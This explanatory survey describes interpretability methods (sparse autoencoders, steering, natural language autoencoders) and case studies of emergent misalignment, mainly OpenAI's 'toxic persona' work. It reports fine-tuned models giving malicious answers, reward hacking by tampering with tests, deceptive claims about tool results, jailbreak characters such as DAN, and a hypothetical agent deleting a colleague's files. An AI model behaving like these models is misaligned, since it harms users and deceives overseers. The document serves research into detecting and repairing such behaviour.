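# Mechanistic case studies of misaligned behaviour in large language models

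## How researchers look inside a large model, and what counts as an explanation

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, with further training, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its developers design the training procedure but do not write the rules by which the finished model works, and in most cases they do not know them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules by recording, comparing and altering the numbers a network computes. Much of the field's early work on language models concerned small networks and harmless skills. Since 2025 researchers have also used its tools on large commercial models that blackmail, cheat, conceal things or break into computer systems, in tests or in real work.

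In this field, misaligned behaviour means conduct that goes against what a model's developers or users want, although the model could have done otherwise. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong has made a mistake, but if it also says it double-checked the sum when it didn't, that is misaligned behaviour. The term describes the act without assuming a motive, which matters because an act that looks like deceit can turn out to have a mundane cause.

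### Three questions about one act

Suppose a coding assistant deletes a colleague's files while tidying up a project. The logs record what the model did, and researchers can measure how often it does the same thing again by resampling, which means running it many times from the same point in the transcript. Finding out what inside the model produced the deletion is harder. The model may have represented the files as rubbish, or it may have represented them as someone else's property while something else pushed it to finish the job. The log would look the same in both cases. Finding out what in training produced that internal state is harder still. One possible cause is a run of training episodes that rewarded finished tasks and never penalised needless deletions.

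Even detailed records of a model's behaviour don't show how the model produces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models can give identical outputs but compute them in very different ways, one by a sound general rule and the other by a shortcut that fails as soon as conditions change. Finding out how a behaviour arose in training takes further evidence. Methods that trace a behaviour to particular training documents generally ignore the model's internal computation, so researchers increasingly combine the two approaches. They use internal analysis to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to test it.

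### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A large language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through dozens of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It has thousands of entries, and researchers can picture it as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Every tool described below treats activations this way.

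A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It reads the list, computes something, and adds the result. Researchers call this running vector, which each layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. In symbols, with hₗ for the residual stream after layer ℓ:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block that transforms each token's vector separately, and h′ₗ is the stream after the attention block adds its output. Because every step is an addition, the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. Researchers can therefore examine what a given part of the model contributed, and can also add a vector of their own.

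The single numbers in an activation mean little on their own because neurons, the units that produce them, tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores far more concepts than it has dimensions. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles, so concepts can share the space with only slight interference. On this account, the natural unit is a feature, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation. Many concepts do behave this way, but researchers have found others that lie along curved surfaces or depend on non-linear combinations.

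### Sparse autoencoders

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and then ask what each part does, or start from a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. The main tool for taking a network apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder D multiplies each strength by that entry's direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

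L = ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over activations from a large body of text. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes most strengths to zero. Without it the SAE could use thousands of entries for every activation, and nobody could read the result. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but a count stays flat under small changes and so gives training nothing to follow. Designers usually also fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise shrink its strengths, lengthen its directions to compensate, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. The penalty has a side effect, in that it pulls down the strengths of features that really are present. A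 common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest entries, with k between 32 and 150 in published work.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary of unnamed directions, called features. To name a feature, people (or, at scale, another language model) look at the texts on which it is most active and describe what they share. A label such as "deception" is therefore a hypothesis about what the direction represents. Dictionaries also have known defects. A general feature can fail to appear because a more specific one has absorbed it, two training runs can yield different dictionaries, and a concept may have no entry at all. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an SAE at a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. That SAE could reveal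 what the model computed elsewhere only if it was also represented at that layer, so researchers needed other tools to see the rest.

### Contrastive vectors, probes and steering

A contrastive vector starts from the concept. The researcher collects texts that show the concept and matched texts that do not, records the activations at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent)

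In a toy model, each activation has three numbers and the concept being studied is concealment. Two texts in which somebody hides something give the activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average (3, 2, 2). Two matched texts in which the same person is open about it give (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1), which average (1, 1, 0). The contrastive vector is the first average minus the second, v = (2, 1, 2). Its length is ‖v‖ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so dividing v by 3 gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

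To read a new activation, the researcher takes its dot product with that direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For h = (0, 3, 4) this gives 0 + 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7. The dot products average 4 for the concealing texts and 1 for the open ones, so the new activation looks like concealment. This calculation is the simplest kind of probe, a classifier or projection that reads a concept off an activation. Researchers can also fit a probe's weights to labelled examples.

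Steering uses the same vector in the other direction. The researcher adds it to the model's activations while the model runs, and watches whether the behaviour changes:

h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and α is the steering strength, given as a fraction of that length. In the example h has length 5, so with α = 0.6 the researcher adds a vector of length 3, which here is v itself. She gets (2, 4, 6), and the reading rises from 3.7 to 6.7. With α = −0.6 she gets (−2, 2, 2) and a reading of 0.7, a little below the average of the open texts. Strength is given as a fraction because activations differ greatly in length between layers and between models, so a vector of fixed size may be overwhelming in one place and negligible in another. Anthropic's team measured strength relative to the average activation length at the layer where they steered, rather than the length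 of the particular activation. The example uses 0.6 to keep the arithmetic easy. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found that the model generally still wrote coherent text at a strength of 0.1.

A contrastive vector isolates a concept only if the texts used to build it are well matched. If all the concealing texts were detective stories and all the open ones were news reports, the vector would mostly encode fiction, and a dot product with it would indicate concealment in any novel. Anthropic's team built emotion vectors from stories in which characters feel the emotions, and personality trait vectors from samples of a model prompted to act out the traits, so both sets of vectors partly reflect how such texts are written.

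### Attribution graphs

An SAE lists the active features but does not show which of them caused others or the output. An attribution graph maps the features that caused one output, as estimated from gradients. A gradient measures how much one quantity would change if another changed by a tiny amount.

In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers first build a replacement model. They swap each MLP block for a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what the block writes to the residual stream while using only a few readable features. Then they run one prompt and compute, for each pair of active features, how much the earlier feature s directly contributed to the later feature t:

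A(s→t) = zₛ · Σₗ [rₜ · Jₗ wₛ(ℓ)]

The strength of the source feature on this prompt is zₛ. The vector wₛ(ℓ) is what the source writes into the residual stream at layer ℓ. Jₗ is a matrix of gradients that carries this contribution forward to where the later feature reads, and rₜ is the direction the later feature reads along. If the source has strength 2 and writes at two layers, and the later feature picks up 0.5 per unit of strength from one and 0.25 from the other, the edge between them has weight 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Researchers hold the attention pattern fixed and block gradients through the other MLPs, so each edge represents a direct influence. They then prune the graph because the raw one has too many nodes for a person to read.

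The replacement imitates the model imperfectly, and a graph drawn on it may cover only part of the real computation. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a subset of a model's parts that together perform some task, typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most methods also explain the choice of one token, and a decision that builds up over a hundred steps of agentic work has no single token at which to draw the graph.

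In earlier circuit analysis, researchers took a small model and one narrow skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and MLP blocks that could reproduce the skill across a dataset. In case studies of large models, researchers mostly use features with human-readable labels to explain specific actions in specific transcripts, and accept that they can account for only part of the computation.

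### Natural language autoencoders

All these tools return numbers or labelled directions that a specialist must interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that returns prose. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. The activation verbalizer (AV) describes one activation in a few short paragraphs, and the activation reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

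Both are modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with a slot in it, and the activation goes into the slot in place of a word. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, with one learned linear step at the end that outputs a vector. The team trains the two together to minimise the reconstruction error

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

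where z is a description the verbalizer wrote for h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller error more likely in future.

To score an NLA, the team reports the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

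where h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is what one gets by guessing the mean every time, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reach 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variation outside the description.

The loss does not require readable English, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code of their own. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The team avoids this with a warm start. Before joint training, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many text snippets, with instructions to imagine what a language model must be attending to at the point where each snippet breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from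 summaries. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During joint training, a Kullback–Leibler penalty grows as the verbalizer's wording drifts from what it learned in the warm start. The team acknowledges that the summaries are one model's guesses about another model's processing, and that they introduce biases of unknown size.

To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, as one would expect if the descriptions held true information in plain words.

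An NLA also allows a new kind of steering, because its reconstructor turns text into vectors. When asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally rhymes with "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentions a rabbit before the model starts the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two vectors. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

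### How far to trust the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain confabulations, which are plausible but false details. For example, the descriptions of the couplet mention a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the problem on ordinary text, where anyone can check a claim against the source. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on documents, then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and judge how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it.

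The NLA's claims about themes were true more often than its claims about details. On a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but wrongly named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Most false claims were near misses like this. The team also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if the NLA had also made it at earlier ones. Anthropic's auditors therefore look for themes in its output and give weight to claims that recur across tokens.

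To test whether the reconstructor could help separate true claims from false ones, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the trend was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant through training, although one might have expected it to fall.

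Outside researchers have since tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and got worse results. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three quarters of the claims in all four released NLAs. Some unsupported claims could still be correct, since they could describe something the model computed but the text never stated. But many were inventions. Given a sentence about the real name of a singer, Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA's output correctly indicated that the text was about to give a real name, but then supplied several wrong ones. When the team trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more frequent as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their frequency stayed flat on Claude.

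The same descriptions are informative even though they are mostly unsupported. A separate model that saw the description but not the original text answered questions about the text's topic, tone and grammar correctly about 80 to 85 per cent of the time, and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. This is possible because training rewards the verbalizer for words that help the reconstructor find the right vector, and naming the wrong Korean king leads the reconstructor to nearly the same region of activation space as naming the right one.

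Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this directly on a released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. He changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2 per cent of them. This figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. Reconstruction survived paraphrase but collapsed when he masked the content words, so the score depended on the gist. His result is consistent with Anthropic's deletion test, because deleting a king's name removes the hint that the text is about Korean kings, while swapping in another king's name keeps it.

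Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes two tests of a description. In one, a listener must tell which of several activations the description belongs to. In the other, the listener must tell a true description of an activation from one containing a single false claim. With the NLA's own reconstructor as the listener, the true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against descriptions with a single false claim, it won 60.2 per cent of 35 comparisons, where chance is 50 and the standard error is 6.7 points. The sample is small and the result is compatible with guessing. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the distinction holds in principle. Successfully reconstructing an activation from its description shows that the description contains enough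 information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true.

Lek and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a correct, informative description can earn no reward. When activations have length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description z is 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, where μ(z) is the mean of all the activations that z fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose mean is zero, the same as the mean of all four. The smallest possible average error therefore stays at 2, and the description earns no reward for halving the possibilities.

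Some of these problems may be fixable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), working with the open model Qwen3-8B, used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 steps of training, and the checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author or the period of a book. It answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. So the descriptions can reveal information that a model represents internally but does not report.

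Neither richer inputs nor longer training improved the score on another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests. In this test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA description whether the mark had misled it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. This is a serious limit for anyone investigating misconduct, who often needs to know whether the model would have done the same thing without a particular cue.

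### From weak evidence to strong

Each tool yields evidence of a certain strength, and many disputes about the cases come down to how much weight a finding can bear.

The weakest evidence is that a feature is active, or that a probe or a description shows a concept, while the model acts. This supports the claim that the concept is present in the model's internal state, but no claim about its role. A feature can be active just because the model is reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Anthropic's team had to discard groups of transcripts for this reason when it scanned Mythos Preview's training transcripts for features such as deception. A probe can also pick up information that later layers never use, or succeed because it is flexible enough to fit the labels itself. A standard check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.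 Repetition strengthens the evidence, but only for presence. The Mythos Preview team counts an NLA's consistent mention of a concept, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence that this concept is represented".

If steering the feature changes the behaviour, the feature has some causal effect on it. Researchers then want to know whether the feature is sufficient (adding it produces the behaviour) and necessary (removing it prevents the behaviour). If removal changes nothing, the feature may still contribute, because models often carry the same information along several routes. If steering does change the behaviour, researchers need to compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same strength, since any large push can disrupt a model. Even then, the vector may work through a different pathway from the one its label suggests, and its effect can reverse as the strength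 increases, as happened with one feature in Mythos Preview. Steering is also a poor measure of how much of the behaviour the feature accounts for. Barez and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation's causal claims hold, how complete it is, and whether it still holds after a change of random seed or a rewording of the prompt.

Agreement from an independent method is stronger evidence, because it tests the label as well as the vector. If an NLA description mentions a plan, the attribution graph shows features for the plan feeding the output, and removing the reason for the plan from the prompt stops the act, then a flaw in one tool cannot explain all three results. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the methods are. An SAE and an NLA that read the same layer both miss whatever that layer does not represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between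 the two, but the claims in NLA descriptions are often more specific than the broad concepts an SAE feature can confirm. Changes to the prompt and discoveries in the training data have much less in common with either method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, reports that its researchers try to corroborate what an NLA suggests by independent methods before they fully trust it.

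The strongest test of an explanation is a case where the true answer is known. Researchers have such cases for claims about the input, which anyone can check, and for model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test whether a method finds it. They don't have them for the claims that matter most in an investigation, which are about what a model intended or was trying to avoid. Denamganaï notes that only claims about the input conversation can be checked without access to the knowledge one hopes to extract. All the confabulation rates above concern such claims, and nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about motives. Model organisms partly fill this gap because their makers know what they trained into them, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

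## Why narrow bad training made GPT-4o broadly malicious

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it by accident while fine-tuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset, usually to teach it one task. They first reported the experiment in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Their dataset held 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole.

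The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it replied that AIs should enslave humans. It advised a user who was tired of their husband to consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Nadaf points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the rate was 6 per cent on a longer list of 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

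Betley and colleagues trained three comparison models to narrow down the cause. The first was trained on secure code, the second on answers that complied with harmful requests, and the third on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly asking for it, for example for teaching purposes. None of them became broadly malicious, so the team suspects that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content. The effect also differs from a loss of safety training, since the insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests. The team also produced the effect in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

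This is puzzling, because the model could have lowered its training error by learning to write insecure code and nothing else.

### Bad advice, bad rewards and no safety training

In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied this question in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at ICLR 2026. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment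 than obviously wrong ones.

The team scored each model on its answers to 44 open-ended prompts, using a second model as grader. The grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. This standard is stricter than the one in the original experiment, so the two sets of rates cannot be compared directly.

Safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became after this kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version when trained on the same bad advice.

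The team then tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out a chain of thought before answering. A grader rewarded inaccurate answers, and broad misalignment appeared again, more strongly in the helpful-only version. This result is more informative about the mechanism than the others because of how little information a reward carries. A language model told to be wrong wrote the thousands of answers used for fine-tuning, and those answers might pass on its character. A reward is only one number per answer, which is far too little to describe a character. Wang and colleagues infer that the training may be drawing on something the model already represents.

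The chains of thought also supported this. Before this training, o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy persona", or AntiGPT and DAN, two characters that internet users invented to get chatbots to ignore their rules.

### Model diffing, step by step

Model diffing compares a model's internals before and after a change, in this case the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the change in activations might reveal what links insecure code to general malice.

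The researchers first trained an SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using text similar to its pre-training data, from which the model first learned to predict text. The SAE's dictionary has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. They chose the base model because they expected the concepts that govern generalisation to form during pre-training. However, a dictionary built before the fine-tuning cannot contain a concept that the fine-tuning creates.

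Next they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts, averaged each feature's strength over the tokens, and subtracted:

Δᵢ = mean(zᵢ, fine-tuned model) − mean(zᵢ, original model)

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i. OpenAI averaged Δᵢ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the features by the result. It calls SAE features "latents" and numbers them by this rank, so latent #1 rose the most on average.

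A feature may become more active without affecting the model's behaviour, so the third step was steering. The researchers added each of the top 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. This identified the ten strongest features, which they also subtracted from the misaligned models, one at a time, to see whether the bad behaviour decreased.

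Only then did they ask what the ten features represented, by reading the texts on which each was most active.

### The toxic persona

The strongest of the ten was latent #10, which the team named the "toxic persona". In ordinary web text it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters, such as German wartime airmen joking about mansions they had fired on. In chat logs it is most active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to drop its rules, and especially on those that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Wang's team found that a randomly chosen jailbreak of this character-playing kind activates the latent more than a randomly chosen ordinary request 96% of the time (an AUROC of 0.96), and more than a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time (an AUROC of 0.93).

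When the researchers added this feature to the original GPT-4o, its answers resembled those of a comic-book villain. Its answer to a prompt offering one wish was unlimited control over everyone's lives. When they subtracted the feature from the misaligned models, misalignment fell. The increase in the feature's activation also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. This was an easy test because the researchers had used many of the same models in the ranking that identified the feature. New models might be harder to classify.

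Another experiment helps explain why training on bad car advice strengthens the toxic persona feature. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with this feature and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its error fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Strengthening the feature is therefore enough to improve the model's fit to bad advice, even if nothing else in the model changes. The same measurement can help predict which datasets will do harm. On this account, the model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and some of them would plausibly give bad advice. Strengthening such a character is an easy way to make the bad answers more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other behaviour.

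Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, whereas steering it with a sarcasm feature made it state more falsehoods. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of any single feature.

The toxic persona feature can also become more active in a model that gives no malicious answers. Wang's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading (here by tampering with a program's tests) instead of doing the task. The model scored zero on the 44 prompts, although the feature had become more active. However, it became more deceptive in other tests, for example by confidently stating results it could only have obtained with a tool it did not have.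 The increase in the feature's activity was a useful warning sign, but it did not show what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

### Repair, and the assistant persona

If bad training mostly strengthens a character the model already had, a little good training might weaken it. Wang's team took the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score dropped to 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, brought the score down to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps.

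The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained above its original level. Training on another subject seems to suppress the general malice but leave more of the insecure coding.

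Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it resisted the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad training could misalign the model again. This does not refute OpenAI's result, because the model is smaller than GPT-4o and the data are different. But good data usually differ from bad data in form as well as correctness, so a quick repair needs to be checked for effects of form.

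In December 2025 OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features at the other end of the ranking, which bad advice had weakened. Many of these relate to answering questions or giving practical advice. The one that fell the most, latent #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages and on explanatory web text that reads rather like ChatGPT. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 per cent of answers incoherent. The other features that reduced misalignment all made answers less coherent.

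Many of the features that best repaired the misaligned models had only a limited ability to make the original GPT-4o malicious when the researchers subtracted them. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic persona and related features as drivers of misalignment, and the assistant features as protection against it. Bad training strengthens the drivers and weakens the protection, and intervening on either can restore good behaviour.

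### From activation differences to attribution

The ranking behind all these results selects the features that changed most, which may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Steering can then test which of the selected features are causal, but it takes too much compute to run on two million features, so a causal feature that changed only a little would never be tested. The method also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

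Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the ranking with an estimate of cause. They take a single model that sometimes misbehaves and collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one good. For each feature they then estimate how much less likely the answer would have been if the feature had stood at its average level. Removing features one by one would again take too long, so they use the gradient g of the loss on the answer:

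δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The loss is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. For example, a prompt's activation might measure 4 along a feature's direction when the average is 1. If the gradient along that direction is −0.5 for the bad answer, then δ = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so removing the excess would raise the loss on the bad answer by about 1.5. If the gradient is +0.1 for the good answer, δ is −0.3. The feature's score on this pair is the difference, 1.8. An equally active feature that affects neither answer scores zero, however much the fine-tuning strengthened it.

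The researchers averaged these scores over tokens and pairs, and compared the 100 highest-scoring features with the 100 whose activation had changed most. In a model trained on wrong health information, using 35 pairs of answers, more of the high-scoring features could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same held for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual and the average level. This assumption can be badly wrong, so the researchers still used steering to check the estimate.

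Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked highest in both cases. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature. It is most active on long, heated political arguments, and steering with it made the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory. Of all the features they steered with, it had the strongest effect on both general misalignment and unwarranted endorsement. Unlike "toxic persona", this label describes a way of talking rather than a character. The attribution results therefore weakened the idea that emergent misalignment works only through villains the model has read about, but they confirmed that a single direction can have a very broad effect.

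### Replications in open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's SAE results directly, but several groups have repeated the work on open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They also trained a matching copy of each on good advice from the same field, to control for the effect of the subject alone. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers from the models trained on harmful advice were misaligned, compared with almost none from the copies trained on good advice.

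The features that rose were related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 promising features by reading their labels, and about a fifth of them caused misalignment when added to a model trained on good advice. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. As a control, the team steered three of the models with features picked at random from the same lists of those that rose most, and these almost never produced coherent misalignment.

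Some results differed from what the GPT-4o work might suggest. A feature's rank did not predict how strongly it could steer, which supports OpenAI's reason for moving to attribution. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently repair misaligned models across the three fields. Restoring features that had been weakened worked well in several models. For example, adding back a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23 to under 2 per cent in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice.

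Both teams found that training data written by people does not have the same effect as data written by models. Wang's team trained GPT-4o on wrong answers and vulnerable code that people had written, and saw misalignment only when the model also became incoherent. The toxic persona feature's activation barely rose. Vetter and colleagues trained their models on web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination, and got the same result. When a language model wrote new questions and answers on the themes of those pages, up to 10 per cent of the trained model's replies were misaligned, and most replies remained coherent. Nobody yet knows whether the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text makes the difference. Emergent misalignment may therefore be rarer in ordinary fine-tuning than in experiments, where the bad data nearly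 always come from a model.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in open models without using an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the 2025 team built a vector by contrasting a misaligned model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones. Adding the vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several other models trained on different bad datasets made them behave better. The vectors from different models pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) mostly above 0.8. The team concluded that different kinds of bad training converge on one direction.

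Nadaf confirmed part of this for three published models from the same group, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models scored 0.90 on an index of how far the training had moved their activations in a shared direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

### Does a persona control the behaviour?

OpenAI's "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" shows that adding persona features to a sound model makes it malicious, and subtracting them from a malicious model makes it behave. In that sense the features clearly control misalignment, but these steering results only partly answer whether bad training produces malice through them.

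Adding a villain feature will produce villainous answers whether or not fine-tuning uses that feature, so the 62 per cent in Gemma 3 shows how powerful the direction is, not why the fine-tuned model misbehaved. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model is a more relevant test, but it can also mislead, because a strong enough push may overcome a behaviour that has another cause. Several of the assistant features, for instance, can stop the misbehaviour even though removing them does little to start it.

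Projection is a cleaner test because it removes an activation's component along a direction and adds nothing. If the persona direction caused all of the misbehaviour, removing it from a misaligned model should leave none. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports this test on a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction cut misaligned answers from about 21 to about 10 per cent, while removing a random direction left them near 22. Nadaf got a reduction of 36 per cent in another Qwen2.5 model. So between a third and a half of the misbehaviour in these models depends on the persona direction. The rest may depend on other features, or the removal may have been too weak.

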